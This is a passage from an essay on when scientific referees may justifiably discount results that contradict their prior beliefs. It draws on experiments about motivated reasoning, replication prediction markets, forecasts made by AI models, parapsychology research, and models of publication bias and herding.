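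The other assumption is that the referees agree on the error rates *a*, *b* and *u*. The sceptic and the believer in psi disagreed about *u*, and Wagenmakers and Bem disagreed about how large an effect a sound study should find if psi exists. Such disagreements can be honest, but both sides have to defend their views as claims about how studies work. An editor can ask for evidence that poor controls leak information, but has nothing to check if a referee says only that they don't believe the result.

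Consistency also helps distinguish a justified discount from a biased one. The forum post *Frequentist Statistics are Frequently Subjective* accepts the parapsychologists' complaint that critics hold them to a higher standard than other scientists. It proposes holding all scientists to a standard high enough to exclude the parapsychologists' results. By the same reasoning, a referee who objects that a certain design often produces false positives in telepathy research should raise the same objection when a memory study uses that design.

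The post also argues that scientific papers should report likelihood ratios, not posteriors. Reporting a posterior would require an author to choose a prior and take account of every other paper on the question, while readers can combine likelihood ratios from separate papers. It recommends above all that authors publish their raw data, so that readers can calculate the ratio for any hypothesis.

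Salamon and Rayhawk, in *Old OB repost*, make a similar argument about conversations. When one person gives a claim 80% and another gives it 60%, the best combined estimate is sometimes more extreme than either, even though 70% may seem the natural compromise.

Suppose two referees each start with a belief of 0.90 and read different contrary studies of the kind in the worked example. If each then reports a belief of 0.70, an editor who averages their conclusions gets 0.70, as though there had been only one study. If each instead reports a likelihood ratio of 3.8, the editor can multiply the ratios and find that the belief should fall from 0.90 to 0.38. Multiplying works only if the studies have independent faults. If both referees read the same manuscript, the editor should count the evidence only once.

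Authors and referees would report different ratios. In the example, the author could report the 16 to 1 that holds if the study is sound, while the referee would report 3.8 to 1 to allow for faults that may not appear in the report. The referee's ratio therefore still depends on a judgement of how often such studies go wrong, but the referee can make that judgement before seeing the result.

Most of the experiments on agreement effects used different questions. Scientists rated the quality of a method or the clarity of a result, and either rating may reasonably depend on what they already believed. The students in the death penalty experiment rated how persuasive each study was, which could mean how strong its evidence was or how far they accepted its conclusion. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty should give the same rating only if they are rating the strength of the evidence.

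### Why a low mark does not reveal its cause

People usually want their beliefs to be true. A behaviourist who has spent a career using rewards has reasons to think that rewards work and would also be sorry to learn that they don't. If the behaviourist marks down a contrary study, the low mark could come from prior belief, from the wish for rewards to work, or from both. Recruiting participants from two opposing camps does not separate these causes, because the camps differ both in what they believe and in what they want to be true.

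People can also be biased without wanting a particular conclusion to be true, for instance by giving too much weight to whatever they learned first. MacCoun cites Tetlock and Levi's argument that it is very hard to establish whether an observed bias comes from motives or from ordinary errors of thinking.

A 1985 experiment by Lord and colleagues comes close to separating a considered discount from an unconsidered one. They repeated their earlier procedure with extra instructions. Telling participants to be unbiased did not remove the effect, but asking them to consider how they would have judged the study if it had found the opposite did. Participants who had deliberately used a prior to judge soundness could have answered that they would have rated a study with the opposite result higher, and kept their original rating. The disappearance of the effect suggests that participants did not endorse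 the discount once they noticed it, though they may also have taken the instruction as a hint about what the experimenters wanted.

Lord concluded that the bias was an error of thinking, since an instruction about how to think had removed it. MacCoun doubts this, because such an instruction might also work against a bias that comes from a motive.

Wishes can also shape the prior itself. Someone may come to believe in telepathy because the idea is comforting, then treat every study exactly as probability theory requires. Testing how that person handles new results would not reveal the problem. An experiment that holds priors fixed can show only whether wishes also affect how people evaluate new results.

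### Checkable features and real flaws

It would suggest bias if a contrary result greatly changed a referee's rating of a specific feature that the report describes in full, such as the randomisation. The scientists in Koehler's study changed their specific ratings less than their general ones, as we would expect if the discount were justified. But a referee who wanted to reject a study while seeming fair would do the same, because a false statement about the randomisation is easier to catch than an unfair general rating.

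MacCoun describes work by Kunda which suggests that people who want to reach a certain conclusion try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and give up if they can't. In one experiment, coffee drinkers' understanding of research methods limited how readily they dismissed findings that caffeine was harmful.

The flaws that referees report give a better test, because an experimenter can check them. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker as a result. MacCoun adds that this extra scrutiny was greatest in people with the strongest emotional convictions. Kelly would defend the extra time if it turned up real faults, but the time alone does not show whether it did.

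An experimenter could tell a justified discount from a biased one by planting known mistakes in some manuscripts and leaving others clean. A referee who checks a manuscript more carefully because its results contradict their beliefs should find more of the real mistakes. A referee who is only looking for an excuse to reject it should also report more mistakes that aren't there. The accidental mistake in Mahoney's manuscript provides only half of this test, because he did not count false complaints.

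Too little scrutiny of agreeing papers is easier to overlook, because the referee makes no criticism that others could examine. In the worked example, half of the unsound studies agree with the referee, so a referee who checked only contrary studies would miss that half, even if every criticism were fair.

Skill with numbers may not protect a referee from bias. *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) summarises research by Kahan and others in which people who were good with numbers applied that skill to evidence they disliked but not to evidence they liked. The participants were members of the public judging politically charged questions, so the finding may not apply to a referee reading a technical paper.

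### Holding the prior fixed

To test whether wishes affect judgment, an experimenter needs people who find two claims equally probable but would much prefer one of them to be false. Colombo, Bucher and Inbar (2015), in *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science*, tried to arrange this with morally offensive hypotheses. They first asked 40 Dutch undergraduates to rate how offensive and how credible 18 hypotheses were. They then chose some offensive ones, such as the claim that men are more successful than women because they have more motivation and cognitive capacity, and some neutral ones, such as the claim that eating pizza every day protects against flu.

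In the main study, 101 people recruited online read six short reports of invented research, three supporting offensive hypotheses and three supporting neutral ones. They rated the offensive research lower on all five questions, including how well the researchers had conducted it (3.36 on a five-point scale, against 3.76 for the neutral research). Colombo and colleagues concluded that moral offence biases people's judgement of evidence beyond any effect of prior credibility.

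Their own figures weaken that conclusion. The neutral hypotheses had an average credibility of 2.4 and the offensive ones 1.65, so readers had some reason to trust the neutral reports more. The gap came from a single neutral hypothesis, that eating breakfast regularly helps people keep a healthy weight, which scored 3.85. Without it the two sets match almost exactly, so leaving it out would have made the comparison fairer. The credibility ratings also came from different people than those who judged the reports.

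A second study, with 141 students in the Netherlands and Germany, found a clear difference only in how plausible the reports seemed, which is where a difference in priors should show. The students did not rate the offensive studies significantly lower on how well they were conducted or how good the evidence was. Colombo and colleagues had promised some of the students money for matching experts' judgements, but this did not shrink the difference in plausibility. Together, the two studies are weak evidence that offence affects judgements of method.

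Colombo and colleagues suggest a better design, in which all participants would first rate the credibility of the same neutral hypothesis. The experimenter would then tell half of them that the hypothesis had morally troubling implications, and all of them would read the same report. Because the prior was measured and the report was identical, a difference between the two groups' ratings would be much harder to attribute to prior belief. The experimenter would still have to make sure that the troubling implications did not themselves make the hypothesis seem less likely.

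In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2024) designed messages from which a Bayesian would learn nothing about the source. Participants answered questions on topics such as crime, immigration and climate change by giving their median estimate, the figure they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. A source then told them that figure was too high or too low, and they judged whether the source was truthful.

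Given the person's own beliefs, a source that always told the truth would have a 50% chance of saying "too high", and so would one that always lied. Because the message is equally likely from either, it should not change the person's trust in the source. The referee with a prior of 0.4 in the worked example was in the same situation. If people trust the source more when it says what they would like to hear, their priors cannot explain the difference.

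Thaler found that what participants wanted to be true affected how much they trusted a source, even when their prior beliefs gave them no reason to trust it more or less. This held for immigration, income mobility, crime, racial discrimination, gender, climate change and gun laws. It is the clearest evidence of this effect described here, but the participants were judging short messages on political subjects, not methods in their own field.

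The design would need changes before an experimenter could use it on referees. The experimenter could ask each referee for the effect size they think is as likely to be too large as too small, and then show them a study suggesting that the effect is larger or smaller than that. But many scientists think bad studies tend to exaggerate effects, and they could reasonably trust a study less for finding a larger effect than they expected. The experimenter would therefore also have to ask referees whether they think this.

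### How far psychologists change their minds

If referees discount contrary results too much, we would expect scientists to change their beliefs by less than probability theory requires. McDiarmid tested this by having psychologists read summaries of published experiments that other researchers were about to repeat on a large scale. For each experiment, the psychologists estimated the size of the effect and the probability that it was more than trivial, meaning that the groups differed by more than a tenth of a standard deviation. Between a year and 18 months later, they read the results of the replications and gave new estimates. The analysis covered 1,096 psychologists.

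McDiarmid used the first two estimates to work out a range of effect sizes that each participant considered likely, assuming a bell curve. He combined this with the replication result, giving more weight to whichever was more precise, to calculate what a perfect Bayesian who trusted the replication would conclude. The table gives the average probability that the effect was more than trivial.

| What the replication result called for | Before | After | Bayesian who trusts the replication |
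|---|---|---|---|
| Less confidence | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| More confidence | 68% | 80% | 97% |

The psychologists changed their confidence in the right direction, but by too little. On average, they made about 60% of the change they should have when their confidence should have fallen, and about 40% when it should have risen. Someone protecting a belief would resist evidence against it more than evidence for it. These psychologists, who on average thought the effects were probably real, seem, if anything, to have resisted the supporting evidence more. These averages are a rough guide because they combine people with very different priors.

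Some participants also rated the quality of the replication's method both before and after its result came out. This is the part of the study closest to a referee's situation. McDiarmid expected people who had believed strongly in an effect to rate the replication lower after it failed. He found little sign of this. One analysis showed a small tendency in that direction, but others did not, and the results do not rule out a small effect. Strong believers also did not become more likely to say that the replication differed in context from the original.

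Defenders and critics of discounting would both have predicted a larger drop. There may have been little reason to doubt these replications, because they were large and specialists had reviewed the plans for some of them before data collection. In that case, any rational discount would have been small. The quality scale also had only three points, which would hide small changes.

McDiarmid also asked participants how much they wanted each finding to hold up, on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who wanted it more lowered their confidence more when the replication warranted less confidence, but they had also started out more confident. Among people with the same prior, each extra point on the scale went with a final belief about two percentage points higher. This suggests that wishes had a small effect, although McDiarmid had not planned the analysis in advance and the result was only just statistically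 significant. By comparison, the average psychologist fell short of the Bayesian figure by 23 points after a disappointing replication.

So wishful thinking does not explain most of the shortfall, and the psychologists' stated opinions of the replications explain only part of it. Those who called a replication high in quality and very close to the original still gave the effect a 17% chance when the Bayesian figure was 4%. They may have had doubts the questions did not cover, such as whether the replication was testing the same thing. Their priors might also have been firmer than the assumed bell curve. McDiarmid calculated that the range of effect sizes they considered likely would need to be about 2.75 times narrower to explain the difference, which he thought implausible. They may instead have been slow to revise their first estimate.

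The experiment may have understated the problem, because psychologists who see the same finding twice can guess that someone is measuring whether they change their minds. To separate reasonable doubt from inertia, McDiarmid would also have needed each participant to estimate, before the results came out, the chance that the replication would give a misleading answer.

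## How often scientists' expectations turn out to be right

If a referee gives many beliefs a probability of 0.9, about nine in ten of them should be true. Suppose only half are. In the worked example, a contrary result leads this referee to give the study a 37% chance of being sound and the belief a 70% chance of being true, when the correct figures are 66% and 21%. The referee applied the formula correctly but started out too confident in the belief, and so discounted a study that was probably sound in favor of a belief that was probably false.

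Whether discounting contradictory results helps depends on how accurate referees' prior beliefs are. The closest thing to a test comes from projects in which researchers predicted whether a published finding would hold up when someone repeated the study.

### Betting on replications

Anna Dreber and colleagues (2015) set up prediction markets on studies that a large psychology project was repeating. Traders bought and sold contracts that paid one token if a finding replicated and nothing if it did not, so we can read the final price as their joint estimate of the probability that the finding would replicate. Before trading, each trader gave their own estimates in a survey. Three similar projects followed, including one by Camerer and colleagues (2018) on social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*.

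*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled the four sets of forecasts and counted a price of 0.50 or more as a prediction of success. A replication generally succeeded if it found a statistically significant effect in the original direction, though the psychology project with 24 findings set a stricter threshold. The last column of the table shows the score of someone who knew only whether most of the findings would replicate and gave the same answer every time.

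| Project | Findings | Replicated | Average market price | Markets correct | Survey correct | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (Dreber) | 40 | 37.5% | 56% | 70% | 58% | 62.5% |
| Economics | 18 | 61% | 75% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology, many laboratories | 24 | 46% | 64% | 75% | 67% | 54% |
| Social science (Camerer) | 21 | 62% | 63% | 86% | 86% | 62% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 63% | 73% | 66% | 51% |

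Researchers evidently know something about which findings will replicate. But the prediction markets in economics did no better than guessing that every finding would replicate, and the first psychology survey did worse than guessing that none would.

Newer studies have found similar or lower accuracy. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) covered classic experiments in social psychology and decision making. The markets and the survey each predicted 18 of the 28 outcomes correctly, or 64%. Predicting that every finding would replicate would have been right 57% of the time.

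The largest effort is SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of human forecast with the results of 37 replications. Prediction markets were right 73% of the time and structured group discussions 68%. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 55% of 274 claims replicated across the whole programme. If the 37 were typical, always predicting success would have been right about 55% of the time. The replication rate depends on how success is defined, and ranged from 29% to 75% across the 13 criteria that Tyner and colleagues tried.

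Expertise seems to help less than one might expect at predicting which findings will replicate. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) compared experienced judges with beginners on 100 claims, 29 of which the researchers then tried to replicate. The experienced judges had an average accuracy of 0.57, not significantly different from the beginners'. Laypeople also did better than chance in a study of 27 findings by Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers, described in Social Science Space's *What does it mean if the public is decent at predicting replication* (2020). The laypeople were right 59% of the time after reading a short description of each study, and 67% when they also learned how strong the original evidence was.

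### Plausibility or strength of evidence

The improvement from 59% to 67% suggests a problem with using these figures to defend priors. Traders could read the original papers, so they knew how strong the evidence was as well as how plausible the claim sounded, and a prior should reflect only the plausibility.

The strength of the original evidence predicts replication fairly well by itself. A *p*-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. In the pooled data, as Chandrashekar and colleagues summarise them, 74% of the findings with an original *p*-value below 0.005 replicated, against 28% of the significant findings above it. Predicting that the stronger group would replicate and the weaker group would not would have been right between 72% and 74% of the time, as often as the markets were. Market prices did contain some further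 information, since they correlated with the outcomes at 0.58, compared with 0.46 for the simple split.

Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, predict how often a finding would be significant again in a repeat of the same size. They base the prediction on the finding's exact *p*-value and an estimate of how large the true effects in its field tend to be. In experimental economics, the predicted rate is 25% for a *p*-value of 0.05 and 40% for 0.01. A finding needs a *p*-value below 0.00006 to have an 80% chance of replicating. When they tested this method on actual replications, its average squared error was lower than that of the prediction markets.

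Their method uses a prior about the whole field and ignores whether anyone finds the particular claim believable, so it discounts welcome and unwelcome findings equally if they have the same *p*-value. A defender of discounting can fairly say that this confirms the value of priors, but it gives little support to a referee who marks down one study because of a belief about its subject.

### Calibration

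The formulas for discounting use the referee's actual probability, so it matters whether the referee is *calibrated*, meaning that the things they call 90% likely happen 90% of the time. Referees also need *resolution*, the ability to tell good findings from bad ones. Someone who gave each of the 103 findings a 49% chance would have been calibrated but would have had no resolution.

The Brier score measures both. It is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score breaks down as follows, where *b* is the base rate:

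Brier score = *b*(1 − *b*) + calibration error − resolution

In the study of 28 classic experiments, *b* was 0.57, and a person who knew only that figure would have scored 0.245. The average survey forecast scored 0.24, and the markets scored 0.22.

A competition for automated forecasts shows how calibration can get worse when the share of claims that replicate changes. Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that no team beat a score of 0.25 in the first round, on 132 claims of which 52% replicated. All the teams beat it in the second round, on 130 claims of which 55% replicated. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* gives the median accuracy as 51% in the first round and 63% in the second.

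In the third round, only eight of 15 teams beat 0.25. The organisers had switched to health research, where 46% of the 41 claims replicated. The teams could still tell which claims were more likely to replicate reasonably well, since 61% of the claims they rated highest replicated, compared with 29% of those they rated lowest. But their most confident predictions succeeded much less often than they expected. The organisers think the teams may have anchored on the higher replication rate of the earlier rounds, though with only 41 claims, some of the decline could be due to chance. Referees who carry their expectations from a familiar topic to a new one could make the same mistake, and without a score they might not notice it.

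### Doubtful findings and unwelcome truths

All these projects repeated published findings, nearly all of them positive, and the forecasters had to pick out the ones that would fail to replicate. A referee whose beliefs are contradicted by a result has to consider whether the result is right and those beliefs are wrong. Someone who is good at the forecasters' task can still be very bad at this.

Suppose a forecaster expected 60 of 100 published findings and was surprised by the other 40, and that 42 of the expected findings and eight of the surprising ones are true. If the forecaster predicts that every expected finding is true and every surprising one is false, 42 + 32 = 74 of the predictions will be right. This is as accurate as the prediction markets were, but the forecaster has rejected all eight of the surprising findings that were true.

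Defenders of discounting would point out that the forecaster was right about 32 of the 40 surprising findings. Critics would reply that only the other eight findings in the set could have taught the forecaster that a belief was mistaken. An overall accuracy rate cannot settle this disagreement, because it doesn't show how often forecasters recognise true findings that contradict their beliefs. To measure that, researchers would have to ask forecasters what they believed before showing them each finding, then count how many of the true findings that contradicted those beliefs they recognised as true.

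Replication is also an imperfect test of truth. In Vu and Faridani's example, an economics finding with a *p*-value of 0.05 has a 16% chance of reflecting an effect close to zero. A successful replication with the same sample size lowers that chance to 2%, but a failed one raises it only to 21%, because a small study will often miss a real effect. The large replication projects used bigger samples, so their failed replications are stronger evidence against the original findings. Still, a finding may be true even if a trader correctly bet that it would fail to replicate.

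### Forecasts of new results

Forecasts of studies whose results are not yet known come closer to measuring a prior, because forecasters have no original result to consult. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, collected all 100 projects posted on a forecasting website between 2020 and 2024. The projects received 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results. The average forecast predicted the actual effect quite well, though forecasters tended to overestimate its size.

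Two of their findings weaken the case for trusting a referee's prior. Expertise in a field did not make forecasts more accurate, and people who were more confident in their accuracy were less accurate. Under the formula for discounting, referees with the strongest beliefs discount contrary results the most. If confidence is as poor a guide among referees as it was among these forecasters, the largest discounts will often come from the referees with the least reason to make them. However, confidence in a forecast of an effect's size is not quite the same as a strong belief that a claim is true, and expertise does help in some tasks. Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, found that scientists predicted social trends better if they had expertise in the subject, used simpler models and relied on earlier data.

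Language models can now make forecasts of this kind. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave several models the plans of economics trials without the results, using only trials whose results came out after the models' training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people ordinarily differ), compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect found in the other papers. These were forecasts of effect sizes, not yes-or-no outcomes, so they have no accuracy rate to compare with a base rate. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and about 80% of the ranges did, so the models were reasonably calibrated, unlike the replication markets.

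Models have a much less consistent record at judging replicability. *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* (Rajtmajer and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of SCORE's three automated systems could tell replicable claims from the rest. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026), people traded alongside software agents trained on 402 earlier replications. Over 30 test claims, these mixed markets did at least as well as the agents alone, except in marketing and education.

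In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025), Saynova, Hansson and colleagues used older language models to simulate the participants in 14 studies, nine of which had replicated. The best model had an F1 score of 77%. F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it identifies. If the score was calculated for the replicable studies, calling all 14 replicable would have scored 78%.

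Scores from different tests are hard to compare for the same reason. The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes* reports that older models were right 81% of the time and neuroscientists 63%. In *SciPredict*, a harder test that includes predicting numerical values, experts were right about 20% of the time and models between 14% and 26%. The experts in the second test did not necessarily know less about their subject, since their questions allowed many more wrong answers.

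### The record on telepathy

The stricter ganzfeld procedures that Hyman and Honorton agreed on allow a rough check of each side's expectations about psi. Sceptics would have expected the effect to disappear under better controls, and believers would have expected it to survive.

The early evidence looked strong. Psi Encyclopedia's *Ganzfeld ESP*, which takes the proponents' side, reports that 12 of the 28 studies with a standard measure of success were statistically significant, when chance would be expected to produce one or two. The first experiments under the new rules then favoured the believers. Hyman objected that only film clips produced this success, and that still pictures, which most earlier studies had used, gave results at chance. The proponents answered that moving images keep participants interested.

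Milton and Wiseman's later collection of studies favoured the sceptics, though the proponents objected that its largest study had used music instead of pictures. The effect did not replicate reliably, as the sceptics expected, but they had not predicted the first round of successes, so neither side was entirely right.

One episode does support the sceptics' habit of suspecting a strong result. Two parapsychologists reviewed 49 ganzfeld studies for flaws and judged Carl Sargent's Cambridge experiments among the best. When the psychologist Susan Blackmore visited his laboratory in 1979, she found errors in how the experimenters chose the targets, including envelopes that did not contain the right codes. Sargent rejected her accusations but would not cooperate with further investigation, and no one has established whether the errors were accidental. The reviewers relied on the written reports,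 whereas Blackmore had good reason to distrust the experiments because she went beyond disbelief and checked how they were run.

A sceptic's prior for psi can't be calibrated against past outcomes the way a prediction market's forecasts can, because sceptics and proponents agree on whether hardly any past psi claims were true. The sceptic has to base the prior on physics and biology, which have excellent track records, and on a judgement about how far those records apply to psi.

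### Agreement and shared error

Agreement among experts is some evidence that their priors are not mostly personal whims. Stefan, Katsimpokis and colleagues (2022), in *Expert agreement in prior elicitation and its effects on Bayesian inference*, interviewed six psychologists at the University of Amsterdam. Each psychologist placed virtual chips on a grid to show how large a "small-to-medium" effect in their field would be if it were real. For differences between groups, the values they considered most likely ranged from 0.1 to 0.6 standard deviations. Four of the six gave fairly similar answers.

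Stefan and colleagues then used each expert's answers to reanalyse 1,710 published tests. The choice of expert affected the Bayes factors but did not necessarily change the conclusion. This is mildly reassuring about the dispute between Wagenmakers and Bem over effect sizes. But the experts said only how large an effect would be, and a sceptic and a believer differ most over how likely a claim is to be true.

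Experts can also agree and be wrong. Those four experts thought correlations between about 0.2 and 0.3 were most likely. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that the original studies in SCORE had an average effect of 0.25, while the replications found 0.10. The comparison is rough, because SCORE covered many fields and its replications included effects that may not exist. But the experts' expectations were close to the published effects and well above the replicated ones, perhaps because the experts had formed those expectations by reading journals.

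Other forecasts have also been too optimistic. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) found that behavioural scientists systematically overestimate how well interventions work and how often published findings replicate. In the pooled replication markets, the average price was 14 percentage points higher than the actual replication rate.

Averaging more opinions does not remove an error that everyone shares. If each referee's estimate is typically off by *s*, and any two referees' errors have a correlation of *r*, then the typical error of the average of *n* referees is:

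*s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

Suppose *s* is 20 percentage points. If the referees' errors are independent, the average of four referees is typically off by 10 points, and the average of 100 by two. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of four is off by about 16 points, and adding more referees never brings the error below 14. Mahoney chose his referees from one journal because he expected them to share a belief about rewards. If that belief was wrong, an editor could not have discovered it by consulting more referees from that journal.

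In one respect this shared error supports the defenders of discounting, because the forecasters trusted published findings too much and should have discounted them more. But the forecasters needed to discount positive findings in general, including the ones they liked.

### How much weight a typical prior deserves

Priors are most useful when people learn how their earlier judgements turned out. Referees seldom do, because no one may ever repeat the study they reviewed. Practice may not make up for the lack of feedback. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that repeat forecasters in general were not more accurate than others, although a panel of motivated repeat forecasters was.

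A referee who has no record of how their own predictions turned out can partly make up for it by learning how often findings of a certain strength replicate in the field. This works only if researchers have repeated enough studies to establish that base rate, and if the new claim resembles the earlier ones. The automated forecasters in the third round of the competition had data on many past outcomes, but from a different kind of research.

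The markets' record gives a rough idea of how far an ordinary expert's opinion can justify discounting a contrary result. Suppose a referee's beliefs are right 73% of the time, as the markets' predictions were. This is probably generous, since the markets combined the opinions of many people who could see the original evidence. In the worked example, a contrary result should then lower the referee's estimate that the study is sound from 70% to 54%, and confidence in the belief from 73% to 41%. The referee can reasonably mark the study down a little, but should also conclude that the belief is more likely false than true.

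The referee would need a prior above about 79% to keep the belief after one such study. Someone who rejects a free-energy machine can justify a much higher prior, because a great many independent tests support the physical laws that rule it out. A behaviourist judging whether prizes spoil children's interest in puzzles had less reason for confidence, because there was a rival theory and colleagues who agreed might have been making the same mistake.

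## What happens to a literature when referees filter it by their beliefs

Referees decide what other people get to read, so discounting results that contradict their beliefs may suit each of them as a reader but can still harm a field when they all do it as referees.

### One hundred studies of the same question

Suppose researchers submit 100 studies like the one in the worked example, and every referee gives the belief a probability of 0.9. The referees accept a paper only if they think it is more likely to be sound than not. They therefore reject every contrary paper, which has a 37% chance of being sound, and accept every agreeing paper, which has an 80% chance.

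| | If the belief is true | If the belief is false |
|---|---|---|
| Contrary papers, all rejected | 18 or 19 | 71 |
| Agreeing papers, all accepted | 81 or 82 | 29 |

Readers see only papers that agree with the belief, whether it is true or false, so they can no longer use the direction of the results to judge which it is. If the belief is false, referees reject 71 studies, of which 56 are sound, and accept 29, of which 15 are unsound. Each referee has reasoned correctly from a prior of 0.9, but their combined rejections keep readers from seeing the evidence that 0.9 was too high.

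Taken at face value, a paper that agrees with the belief is 2.8 times as probable if the belief is true as if it is false. Three such papers will raise a reader's confidence in the belief from 0.9 to 0.995, and five will raise a newcomer's from 0.1 to above 0.95.

The reader who started at 0.9 has counted the shared prior twice. The referees used it to choose the papers, and the reader then combined it with those papers as though they were independent evidence. A reader who knows about the filter, but not how many studies the referees rejected, should stay close to 0.9. The newcomer did not use that prior directly, but unknowingly absorbed it through the referees' choice of papers.

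To correct for the filter, readers would need to know how many studies researchers had submitted and why referees had rejected some. Someone who knew that only 29 of 100 studies had been published, and that the other 71 contradicted the referees' belief, could conclude that the belief was almost certainly false. Knowing only the number of rejections would not be enough, because referees might have rejected the 71 for having too few participants.

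A filter that lets a few contrary papers through can be just as misleading. If the belief is false and referees accept one contrary paper in ten, about seven will be published alongside the 29 that agree. This looks like healthy disagreement and is close to the mixture we would expect if the belief were true and there were no filter. A reader who takes all 36 papers at face value will find odds of over 800 million to one in favour of the belief, while one who knows the acceptance rates will find odds of about 14,000 to one against it.

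In this example, the published papers will on average move trusting readers towards the truth only if at least 31% of contrary papers appear. Authors can resubmit rejected papers elsewhere. Suppose that one referee in ten doubts the belief enough to accept contrary papers, and that each journal consults one referee. Then 27% of contrary papers will have appeared after three submissions, and 41% after five, which is enough. Resubmission can therefore correct the literature if authors persist and some referees dissent, but not if every referee shares the belief.

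### How a false claim becomes an accepted fact

In *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, Nissen, Magidson and colleagues modelled this process with a filter that favours positive results rather than results the referee believes. Researchers test a claim repeatedly, and journals publish every positive result but only some of the negative ones. Readers know the tests' error rates and update their confidence in the claim by probability theory, but they don't allow for the unpublished results. Testing stops when readers are confident enough either to reject the claim or to "canonise" it, meaning treat it as fact.

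Suppose that a test finds an effect 5% of the time if the claim is false and 60% of the time if it is true. A positive result multiplies the odds on the claim by 12, and a negative one divides them by about 2.4. If the claim is false, 100 tests should give about five positive results and 95 negative ones. Readers who saw them all would have no doubt that the claim was false. But if all five positive results appear and only ten of the negative ones do, the odds on the false claim rise more than 40-fold.

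With these error rates and a strict standard of proof, Nissen and colleagues found that readers were likely to accept a false claim as fact unless negative results were at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones. True claims were nearly always accepted. Requiring more evidence did not reliably help, because when published papers on average favour a false claim, reading more of them makes readers more certain of it.

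Some real filters are strong enough to cause this problem. Nissen and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Of 38 positive trials, 37 appeared in journals as positive. Of 24 negative trials, three appeared as negative and five appeared as positive because their authors had reframed them. The analysts could count the missing trials only because they were registered. Nissen and colleagues think researchers in most fields usually can't estimate the size of the bias.

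The journals in the model favour positive results. Referees who filter by belief would keep those results out while most people doubt a new claim, and would filter as the journals do only once the claim had become popular. In the basic model, the readers' starting belief usually made little difference to whether they canonised a false claim, because the journals applied the same filter whatever anyone believed. If referees filter by belief, the starting belief matters much more.

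Nissen and colleagues also tried letting journals publish more negative results as belief in the claim grew, on the grounds that editors like surprises. This greatly reduced the number of false claims that readers accepted. They cite a possible case from evolutionary biology. The first papers on whether symmetrical animals are more attractive to mates all reported strong links. Papers that found no link became more common later, perhaps because such results became interesting once people accepted the idea. Referees who discount contrary results would have the opposite effect, making negative results hardest to publish just when the field was about to accept the claim.

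### Herding

A field can also reach a firm belief by luck and then protect it. Suppose everyone in the worked example starts with 50% confidence in the belief. Referees then think both kinds of paper are more likely sound than not, so they accept both. They begin to reject contrary papers only when their confidence passes 78%. Two agreeing papers are enough to raise it to 89%, and even if the belief is false, there is an 8% chance that the first two studies will both agree with it. If they do, readers will see no contrary papers from then on.

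Park, Peacey and Munafò (2014), in *Modelling the Effects of Subjective and Objective Decision Making*, studied a similar danger, herding. In their model, a stream of scientists each privately favour one of two hypotheses (Nature News, *Peer reviewers urged to speak their minds*). They run experiments whose results are imperfect but right on average, with more noise on controversial topics (LSE, *Can peer review be improved*, 2014). Another scientist reviews each paper they write. Published papers then influence what later scientists conclude, so later papers contain less new information, and the field can settle on the wrong hypothesis.

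Park and colleagues found that some subjectivity in referees' decisions can help, because it curbs the herding. This seems to favour letting referees use their beliefs when those beliefs rest on evidence that the journals lack. In the example above, a referee who has run a similar study and privately found a contrary result should be 67% confident, not 89%, and would accept a contrary paper. A referee who knew only the published papers would reject it, and that opinion would only repeat what the journals have already printed.

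So the finding supports referees who use independent knowledge, but it doesn't help a field whose referees all learned their opinion from the same papers. The finding also comes from a model, which other researchers told Nature News was too unrealistic to offer any practical lesson about peer review. Munafò told Chemistry World's *Behaviour model hints at how peer review can stop scientists adopting the wrong hypotheses* that peer review may perform better than people sometimes think. The University of Bristol's *New ‘peer review’ model would improve quality and veracity of scientific research* recommends that scientists also comment on papers after publication, which would let them express doubts without keeping the paper from anyone.

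Publishing everything would not guarantee agreement either. Suppose two people both give psi a 50% probability but disagree, like the earlier sceptic and believer, about how faulty experiments go wrong. After one positive study and one null study, their probabilities will be 45% and 84%. After three of each, they will be 34% and 99%. If people discuss methods only with colleagues whose conclusions are fairly close to theirs, these two might still talk after the first pair of studies but not after the third, so more data would have made their disagreement about methods harder to settle. The remedy is to discuss, before the results arrive, how such studies go wrong.

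### When a filter improves a reader's beliefs

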